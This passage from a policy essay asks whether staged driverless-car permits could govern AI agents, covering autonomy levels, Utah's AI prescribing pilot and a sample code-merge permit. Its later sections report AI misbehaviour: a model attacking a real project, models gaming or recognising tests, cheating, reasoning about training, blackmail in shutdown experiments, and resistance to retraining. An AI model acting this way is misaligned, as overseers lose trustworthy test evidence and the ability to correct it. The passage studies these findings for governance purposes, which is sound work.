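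Staged testing also raises a problem of consent, because pedestrians near a test car, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. London and Danks accept that this objection is legitimate, but reply that some learning has to happen in public and that the best protection is a regulator able to halt the experiment in time. California's experience with Cruise suggests that this protection is weaker if the company controls the information.

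Their reasoning depends on people not knowing how a system will behave in new situations. People know even less about where a general AI system will end up than about where a delivery truck will, so the case for testing general AI in stages is stronger. But this uncertainty is no reason to expect the system to pass, and many drugs fail their staged trials.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

The SAE levels of driving automation have encouraged researchers to look for a similar scale for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites them as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. It then adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the user's role.

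| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks; the user makes the plans |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Takes the lead but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Acts alone; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

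A car with a safety driver is hard to place on this scale. It acts without asking, like a Level 5 agent, but the driver can take over at any moment, as a user can at Level 2. The scale mainly measures how much an agent involves its user, rather than whether someone is ready to step in.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent can still ask before each step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction to organisations that use agents. At its third level, an agent may act only if a human approves or if the organisation can reverse the action or limit the damage.

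Feng and colleagues also propose something close to a permit. An outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the nonprofit evaluator METR, would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, and would have to renew the certificate if the agent got new tools or moved to a new setting. But the certificate would confirm only that the agent involves its user as much as the developer claims, while the DMV has the harder task of judging whether a car is safe to operate without a safety driver.

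Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general models, are meant to address that harder question. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted to behave well even though it is capable of harm. A company that wants to remove a human reviewer cannot count that reviewer among the controls, so it has to show that the remaining controls are enough or rely on one of the other arguments.

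*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act to propose who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. It divides agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at Levels 1 to 3, where they are more clearly in charge, and developers would bear more of it at Levels 4 and 5. Users would still have some responsibility for very autonomous agents, because they might deploy them carelessly if they were free of liability. Interface acknowledges that the comparison with vehicles is incomplete, because Britain authorises vehicles before they go on the road and no comparable scheme exists for agents. It asks whether the most autonomous agents should need authorisation in high-risk settings, but does not answer.

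In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) make the most direct use of the driving comparison. They want agents to assist people first, then collaborate with them, then work alone under human review, and finally act with full autonomy within rules that people set. They say driving automation succeeded by advancing gradually from cruise control and lane-keeping to cars that need no driver.

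That history does not fit robotaxis very well. Waymo's test cars were meant to drive themselves while safety drivers were still aboard, and Mercedes, which did move up the levels one at a time, has paused Level 3. Removing the safety driver is a better precedent for AI agents than the long development of driver assistance. But the rule Cheng and colleagues draw from their history, that people should step back only after measured improvement, still makes sense. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar sequence but calls its last stage "governed autonomy".

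### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah already gives AI systems staged permission to do work that normally requires a human professional. In October 2026 the state let an app from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients scan their faces and answer health questions, and the app scores the acne and picks a treatment. It can choose from only eight drugs, all topical, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

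The company described the stages in a post that The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes.

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
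| 3 | No stated limit | None stated | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

To advance, Nolla needs the state's written approval and at least 95% agreement between the app and the reviewing physicians. The app must also never miss a "hard stop", a case where the patient does not qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). California requires a minimum number of test miles but no comparable score.

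Utah also makes it easier to take permission back. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla has permission for 12 months, only for the service it described, and may not disclaim liability for harm. The state may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company must report a serious failure or injury within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription, whereas Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks after its crash.

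Utah's choice of domain does more for safety than its test stages do. The patient numbers are small, and by the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious injury would rule out only a risk above 3%, while 500 would rule out only a risk above 0.6%. Either risk would be alarming for an acne cream. The main reason to think the pilot safe is that doctors already know what these drugs do, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

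An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, had a rougher start. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from it. After about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, and physicians were still authorising every request.

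Utah also fixed a flaw in Doctronic's test by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before the company can advance, instead of 250 in total. A good record with blood-pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants, just as a good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeways.

The state involved the licensing board before approving the Nolla pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects that AI should not practise medicine on its own. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, told KSL that the state wants to find out whether the idea could be beneficial (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

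It is too early to know. The pilot began on 5 October and its first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so it cannot reach monthly sampling before late December. The pilot also tests a product that does one narrow task. Utah has shown that a government can write this kind of permit for something other than a car, but not yet that it can write one for general AI.

### A permit to merge software changes

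Programming offers a fuller test of the idea. When a programmer changes a company's software, a colleague usually reviews the change before merging it into the shared code that the company runs. Suppose a hotel-booking company wants an AI agent to merge its own changes with no human review. A permit might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the permit | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | The company, for one agent with a named model, instructions and tools |
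| Domain | Code for the public web pages; changes of up to 200 lines; at most 30 merges a day |
| Off limits | Payments, passwords, customer data, the automated tests, the logs, and the agent's own instructions and access rights |
| Fallback | Leave the change unmerged and pass it to a programmer |
| Stage 1 | A programmer approves each change before the merge, for at least 4,500 changes |
| Stage 2 | The agent merges, and a programmer reviews every change within a day, for another 4,500 |
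| Stage 3 | The agent merges, and programmers review a random 10% and every change that caused trouble |
| Monthly report | Merges, reversals, and changes passed to programmers |
| Report within 24 hours | Any serious fault, and any attempt to act outside the domain |
| Restriction | Automatic return to Stage 1 if programmers reverse more than 2% of a week's merges, or if monitoring fails |
| Suspension | A serious fault, or an action outside the domain |
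| Revocation | Concealing evidence from the body that issued the permit |

The domain covers work that the company can undo. If the agent spoils a web page, a programmer can restore it in minutes, but nobody can recall leaked customer data. The tests are off limits because an agent that can edit them can make sure it passes. Like a limit on fleet size, the daily cap restricts how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices.

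The number of test changes needed depends on how reliably reviewers catch serious faults. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, and *d* the share of serious faults that reviewers catch. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no serious faults in *n* changes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 3/(*dn*). If the company will accept one serious fault in 1,000 changes and its reviewers catch every serious fault, it needs 3,000 changes without one.

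Real reviewers miss faults, especially when an agent is usually right. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a design for agents that earn autonomy one skill at a time, notes that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. It recommends planting occasional errors. Suppose the booking company plants 50 faulty changes and its reviewers catch 40. That suggests they catch 80% of faults, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. At 66%, the company needs about 4,500 clean changes, or five months at 30 a day. If the reviewers actually caught only 20%, the same record would rule out only fault rates above one in 300.

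The rules for losing autonomy also draw on Weber and Taneja's design, in which an agent is demoted automatically but promoted only with evidence and a person's authorisation. Their small trial measured the quality of an agent's answers, so it did not test whether these rules work.

The company might also have to withdraw permission even when the agent itself has not changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in normal markets. If markets become chaotic, the evidence from those tests no longer applies, and the agent should have to ask for approval again. A queued trade should not go through under the earlier permission. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, but the booking company could use the same rule during a cyberattack.

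California's history suggests three more conditions. After a serious fault, the company should have to disclose everything it knows without waiting to be asked, which Cruise failed to do. Its logs should cover what happened after the fault as well as before. Someone outside the company should decide when the agent can resume, because Waymo wrongly judged that its cars were ready to return to freeways.

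Several parts of the driverless permit transfer easily to AI agents, and some work better for software. A car has to detect when it is leaving its domain, but the company can deny the agent access to the payment code. The company can also record every action the agent takes, cancel its access in seconds, and test a new version on thousands of old changes whose faults are already known.

The test stages are harder to transfer. People notice most crashes at once, but a security hole can go undiscovered for months, so a clean record is always provisional. Model updates are also a problem, because the booking company's permit covers a named model. If the developer replaced the model every four months, an agent that had to restart its test each time would never finish Stage 1. The issuer would have to let the company count some evidence from the old model, or accept tests on past changes in place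 of new ones.

### AI law in December 2026

None of the main American laws on frontier AI requires a company to get permission before it lets a system act without human review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

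A published framework resembles a safety case that no agency has to accept before the company goes ahead. Incident reports work much like California's crash reports and arrive after the harm. An audit may find weak safeguards, but a developer does not have to pass one each time it gives a system more freedom. These laws also regulate the developers of large models and not the businesses that use them, so the booking company could let its agent merge changes without telling anyone.

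Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a permit, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would cover only the model's release, so one customer could have a person check its every action while another used it with no supervision. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

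Some companies have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Under these agreements, it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six large companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December.

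An embedded evaluator at Cruise might have heard about the dragging the next morning. But the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under voluntary agreements and have no legal power to stop a system. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work for agencies that can restrict a bank's business. The DMV has that kind of power over driverless cars, but no staff inside the companies.

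## Where general AI differs from a driverless car

The argument for staged permits assumes that general AI resembles a driverless car in the ways that matter. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, thinks the two have a lot in common. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written for IEEE Spectrum in 2023 before California suspended Cruise, she explains that both make statistical guesses, a driving system about the car's next movement and a large language model about the next word.

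Cummings draws five lessons from driverless cars. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Its statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement when information is missing. Developers must maintain a system for as long as people use it. Many machines together can cause problems that a single machine would not. She wants regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly.

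Waymo's crash record since then is better than her article would suggest, although cars that drive into floodwater and closed lanes fit her warning about unpredictable failures. Even if cars and general AI fail for similar reasons, the same permits may not work for both, because California's system relied on facts about cars that may not hold for general AI.

### Listing and enforcing a domain

A robotaxi's permit names roads, speeds, hours and weather, and the company can program the car to refuse a trip outside those limits. The tasks of a general AI system are harder to list. An AI agent that can send email can book a meeting room, accept a contract or admit fault in a legal dispute. Ten tools can also be combined in more than a thousand ways, and an agent that can both read customer records and post to the web can do harm that neither tool allows alone.

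Interface acknowledges that cars have a narrower scope than agents. It grades agents by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools, from a closed system to the whole web.

The contrast is less sharp because a car's domain does not list everything the car will meet either. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes on freeways where they had permission to drive. Cummings notes that a car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun's angle has changed. The domain mainly keeps a car out of places where its makers have little reason to trust it. People can similarly limit an agent's access instead of listing its tasks. For example, if the company let its agent email only colleagues, the agent could not accept a contract, however it interpreted its instructions.

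These limits have to hold even if the agent misunderstands where it is. In 2026 Anthropic investigated security incidents that arose during tests of its model Claude. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A regulator would therefore need to test the limits directly rather than rely on a description of them.

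A permit can still specify the accounts, files and sums of money an agent may use, but it restricts the agent less as that access grows. For example, an agent with a web browser, a payment card and the ability to run its own programs can attempt most of what a person can do at a computer.

### Finding a human baseline

Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because police record crashes and governments estimate mileage. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often office workers send misleading emails or analysts misread a spreadsheet. Researchers can also count crashes per mile, but office work has no equivalent unit because a task can take a minute or a month.

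Comparing an automated system with a human baseline is difficult even for cars. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that simple comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles cause practical problems when governments certify vehicles. It recommends comparing like with like and checking whether the risk has moved from one group of people to another. An AI system that handles insurance claims could make fewer mistakes than clerks overall, but more on claims from people who write poor English.

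A company with no baseline can create one by giving the same insurance claims to clerks and to the AI agent, then having reviewers grade the results without knowing who did which. If both make serious mistakes in 2% of cases, the company needs about 2,400 cases from each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's rate is at most one percentage point higher. A large insurer could manage that. But the result would apply only to that kind of claim, and a general system does thousands of kinds of work.

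Utah's prescribing pilot takes an easier approach and measures how often the app agrees with physicians. This treats the physicians as correct, so it cannot reveal a mistake that they and the app both make.

Some AI work has no human equivalent. No employee reads every message in a large company each night or negotiates with thousands of other agents at once. Interface points out that some harms from agents, such as misinformation, may become visible only over time or at a large scale, so grading one case at a time would miss them. For work like this, a regulator would have to decide how much harm is acceptable without being able to compare it with the harm people already tolerate from each other. Permits based on a comparison with humans are practical only for tasks that someone has measured.

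### Harms that nobody can undo

California learned about driverless cars from frequent small failures. The DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways before their mistakes in construction zones had hurt anyone. This works only if small failures come before large ones. With general AI, the first serious failure could be irreversible, for example if a system helped someone make a biological weapon or copied itself to computers its developers did not control.

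Staged deployment also does less to limit this kind of harm. A company that runs 100 cars instead of 1,000 endangers about a tenth as many people, because each car can hurt only those near it. Limiting an AI system to 100 users gives no such protection against a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 10,000 uses without a catastrophe could not rule out a risk of 3 in 10,000 per use, which would mean about 300 catastrophes in a million uses.

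A system that could cause a disaster may first show the same fault in a milder form. The ITF wants governments to require reports of safety incidents, including disengagements during testing, which California stopped collecting in 2026. It says data on near misses may also be useful, and recommends formal procedures, like those in aviation, so that every company learns from incidents at the others.

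AI developers can also replay a near miss and run several models through variations of it, which would be difficult with a car crash like Cruise's. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project that had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the institute recreated the situation with simulated services, then built 100 other scenarios and ran eight models through them to see how common the behaviour was.

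Near misses are useful only if a fault causes small problems before it causes large ones. An AI system might behave well only because it cannot yet do anything worse, and its next version might be able to. A developer therefore needs a good safety case before the first use if the possible harm is irreversible. Staged permits can deal with mistakes that people can repair.

### Behaviour under test

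With driverless cars, any attempt to game a test would come from the manufacturer rather than the car. Volkswagen was caught in 2015 selling diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. ITF worries about a milder version, in which manufacturers tune their vehicles to a fixed set of test scenarios, and it recommends changing and randomising the scenarios. With general AI, training can produce a system that games its tests in a similar way without anyone intending it.

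Researchers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers followed one model through training meant to improve its abilities, before it had any safety training. They gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to about 21%. It also reasoned more about who might be watching and what a grader would reward. This may happen because guessing what a grader will reward helps a model score well on many kinds of task.

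In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 55% of runs to 3% after safety training, and misbehaviour fell from 95% to less than 1%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI found that newer Anthropic models made far fewer unauthorised attacks than Mythos 5, but also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. The institute therefore cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

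Test results can be misleading when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises half of all tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 5% of cases. If the next version recognises nine tests in ten, they will see it in only 1%, even though the model behaves as before in ordinary use.

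A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. When researchers replayed the situation and asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person, yet it carried on attacking when it resumed the task. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes this as a gap between knowing the consequences of an action and giving them weight when acting. Questioning a model about safety, like giving a learner driver a written test, therefore checks what it knows but not how it acts.

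Models can also pass tests by breaking the rules. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. If a permit depended only on correct answers, those obtained by cheating would count toward it.

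Some models reason about their training as well as their tests. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions during training would shape future models. A July paper listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that the reinforcement learning used to train production models increased reward-seeking, or doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. If developers train models on failures found in a permit's tests, some of the improvement may come from the models learning what the tests reward.

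Critics think researchers make too much of such findings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which UK AISI complained that many tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, models threatened to blackmail a user who planned to shut them down, but the researchers had set out to produce that result. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that such experiments often left the models no acceptable alternative. Other results are reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research in four advanced models. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled.

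These are good reasons to doubt that today's models are generally plotting against their developers, but weaker reasons to trust a test result. In reporting on later sabotage tests, UK AISI said it could not rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. The July 2026 incident happened during a routine test of ability, which nobody had designed to tempt a model into attacking strangers.

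This difference weakens testing before release more than it weakens the rest of the permit system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. According to the institute, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios such as resisting shutdown.

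Live monitoring has the same weakness if a model behaves well only when it believes people are watching. Its record under monitoring would be weak evidence of what it would do once the monitoring stopped. The company could keep reviewing a random sample of actions indefinitely without revealing which ones it will check, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions. Removing all monitoring would be harder to justify, because no earlier stage could have tested how the model behaves without it.

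### Updates and shared faults

Cummings describes a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. She uses the crash to explain why developers must keep updating AI systems. A model that used to work can become unreliable when the world changes or when a fleet moves to a city with different buses.

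Updating the software also makes earlier evidence about it less relevant, and any new fault affects every copy, as in a robotaxi fleet. Cummings mentions a traffic jam in which 20 Cruise cars stopped together after losing their connection to the company.

General AI models run in more copies than driving systems do, and the copies do more varied work. A faulty driving update affects one company's cars, but a faulty update to a popular language model could disrupt a hospital's records, a bank's customer service and a shop's accounts on the same morning, possibly without any of them knowing that they depend on the same model. An attacker who finds a way to mislead one copy can also try it on all the others.

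Shared faults also weaken one of the cheapest substitutes for human review, having a second AI system check the first. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and the checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake, 0.1% of cases will contain an undetected serious mistake. If the checker is a copy of the same model with the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 1%.

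Copying makes faults easier to repair, though, because a developer can correct every copy at once, which no one can do with human employees. The developer can test the old and new versions side by side on the same work before switching, send the update to a small share of users first, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. California lets companies install new driving software without a new application. That would be risky for general AI, but a permit could require this kind of gradual update. The permit could also limit how much critical work depends on a single model, much as the DMV can limit the size of a fleet.

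### Taking permission back

Waymo owned all its cars and could stop them within a day. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control, because it can close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that leading American companies have largely kept their most powerful models on services they control.

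Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers. Kumari (2026) explains in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that they can also change the model, including its built-in safeguards. Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3, delayed its launch by two weeks for more safety testing. Z.AI could now publish a safer version, but it could not make people who already have copies of the old one stop using it.

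Even the developer of a closed model can withhold a capability only for a while. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suspending a closed model for a year could therefore leave people using a comparable open model that nobody can suspend.

A government can still regulate the businesses that use open models. A hospital needs a licence to treat patients whether it rents its AI system or runs one on its own computers, and it could lose permission for unreviewed use of the system. Regulators can find the hospital and penalise it. Criminals who use open models privately do not apply for permits, so the decision to publish the weights is the last one a developer or a government can control for harms those criminals could cause.

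Even a closed model is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. People could still travel when Waymo left the freeways. Suppose instead that a hospital has relied on AI agents for five years to schedule surgery and no longer employs anyone who knows how to do it. Suspending the agents would force the hospital to cancel surgery, so a regulator would want much stronger evidence of danger before acting. The hospital would also have more reason to argue that a fault was minor.

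Permits could require users to remain able to work without AI. The hospital could keep a few trained schedulers and run the department without AI one day a month. That would reduce the savings that made the agents attractive, and a business under pressure to cut costs might let the practice lapse. But the requirement would keep suspension a realistic threat, and the monthly drill would show whether the staff could still cope.

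### Outside controls and an AI's own deference

A permit to remove the safety driver relaxes an outside control and leaves the design of Waymo's car the same. The DMV can order the driver back without any change to how the software responds to people.

An AI system may also have deference, a tendency to accept human correction that developers try to train into it. The phrase "relaxing human oversight" can blur the difference between this deference and outside controls. A hotel-booking company that stops reviewing its agent's software changes has removed an outside control, but the agent will still stop when told to. Removing the agent's deference would mean training it to follow its own judgement when people object.

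The company can bring the reviewer back the next day if it regrets the removal, but a developer that regrets weakening the agent's deference will want to retrain the agent, which may judge the retraining to be a mistake and try to prevent it. The same poor judgement that made it unwise to weaken the agent's deference could also lead the agent to resist having it restored. Robotaxis have no views about whether they should have safety drivers, so California's experience does not test this risk.

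Early signs suggest that a model's behaviour in training could affect later attempts to correct it. Apollo Research reported reasoning in which GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives a different reason for caution. It argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their current guidelines as provisional, but if Forethought is right, releasing a model from deference even as a trial could affect later models.

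A sceptic can answer that developers would still have outside controls. They can save a copy of the model before changing it, then shut down the new version and restore the old one without the new version's cooperation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* adds that the shutdown experiments do not show that current models care about their own survival, because apparent self-preservation can arise as a side effect of pursuing a goal.

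The saved copy is a good safeguard as long as the developer controls every computer on which the new version runs. It is much less useful if the system has copies elsewhere or can hide what it is doing. An agent that has to finish a task by Friday has a reason to avoid being switched off on Thursday, even if it does not care about surviving. Avoiding shutdown can do harm even when it is only a side effect of pursuing a task. Deference is a backup in case the outside controls fail to prevent this.

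A completely obedient AI agent would help a dishonest company falsify its accounts, which is a strong argument for letting AI systems refuse some orders. Refusing openly does not make an agent harder to correct, whereas lying to its developer or blocking a shutdown does. Developers can therefore allow such refusals and still be able to correct the system.

California's driverless cars are a poor precedent for letting AI defer less to humans, because the state required more obedience from the cars as the safety drivers left. With no driver to take instructions, the car itself has to respond to them. California's 2026 rules let emergency officials order driverless cars away from an area. Federal rules also require obedience, and Waymo had to recall its fleet in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

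### Sorting uses of general AI

These differences apply more to some uses than to others. The table lists the ones that clearly matter for several uses, assuming that the developer runs the model itself unless it has released the weights.

| Use | Differences that clearly apply | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing acne treatments from a list of eight drugs | Updates and shared faults | 1 |
| Merging changes to a company's public web pages | Behaviour under test; updates and shared faults | 2 |
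| Office work with email, a web browser and a payment card | Domain; baseline; behaviour under test; updates and shared faults | 4 |
| Designing and training new AI models | Domain; baseline; irreversible harm; behaviour under test; updates and shared faults | 5 |
| Publishing the weights of a highly capable model | All of these, and withdrawal | 6 |
| General release from human control | All of these, and loss of deference | 7 |

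The permit model fits the first two uses fairly well because each has a limited domain, someone can check the work, and most mistakes are easy to repair. The web-page agent may recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, but its limited access restricts what it can do.

Office work is harder because it covers so many kinds of task. A company can make it more like the web-page case by granting separate permissions for scheduling, answering customers and making small purchases. The company would lose some of the convenience of a general assistant, but each permission could have its own evidence and limits. The work of an AI system that designs other AI systems is difficult to divide in this way, because a fault in it could pass into a successor with much wider access.

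A use can also move down the table without anyone deciding to move it. If a company keeps adding tools to its web-page agent and dismisses the programmers who could replace it, the agent gets a wider domain and becomes harder to withdraw, even if its permit still describes the original job.

The number of differences is only a rough guide, because some matter more than others. An AI system that operates equipment in a laboratory holding dangerous viruses could have a narrow domain, a good human baseline and an off switch within reach. It would still be poorly suited to learning from small failures, because a single escaped virus could start an epidemic.
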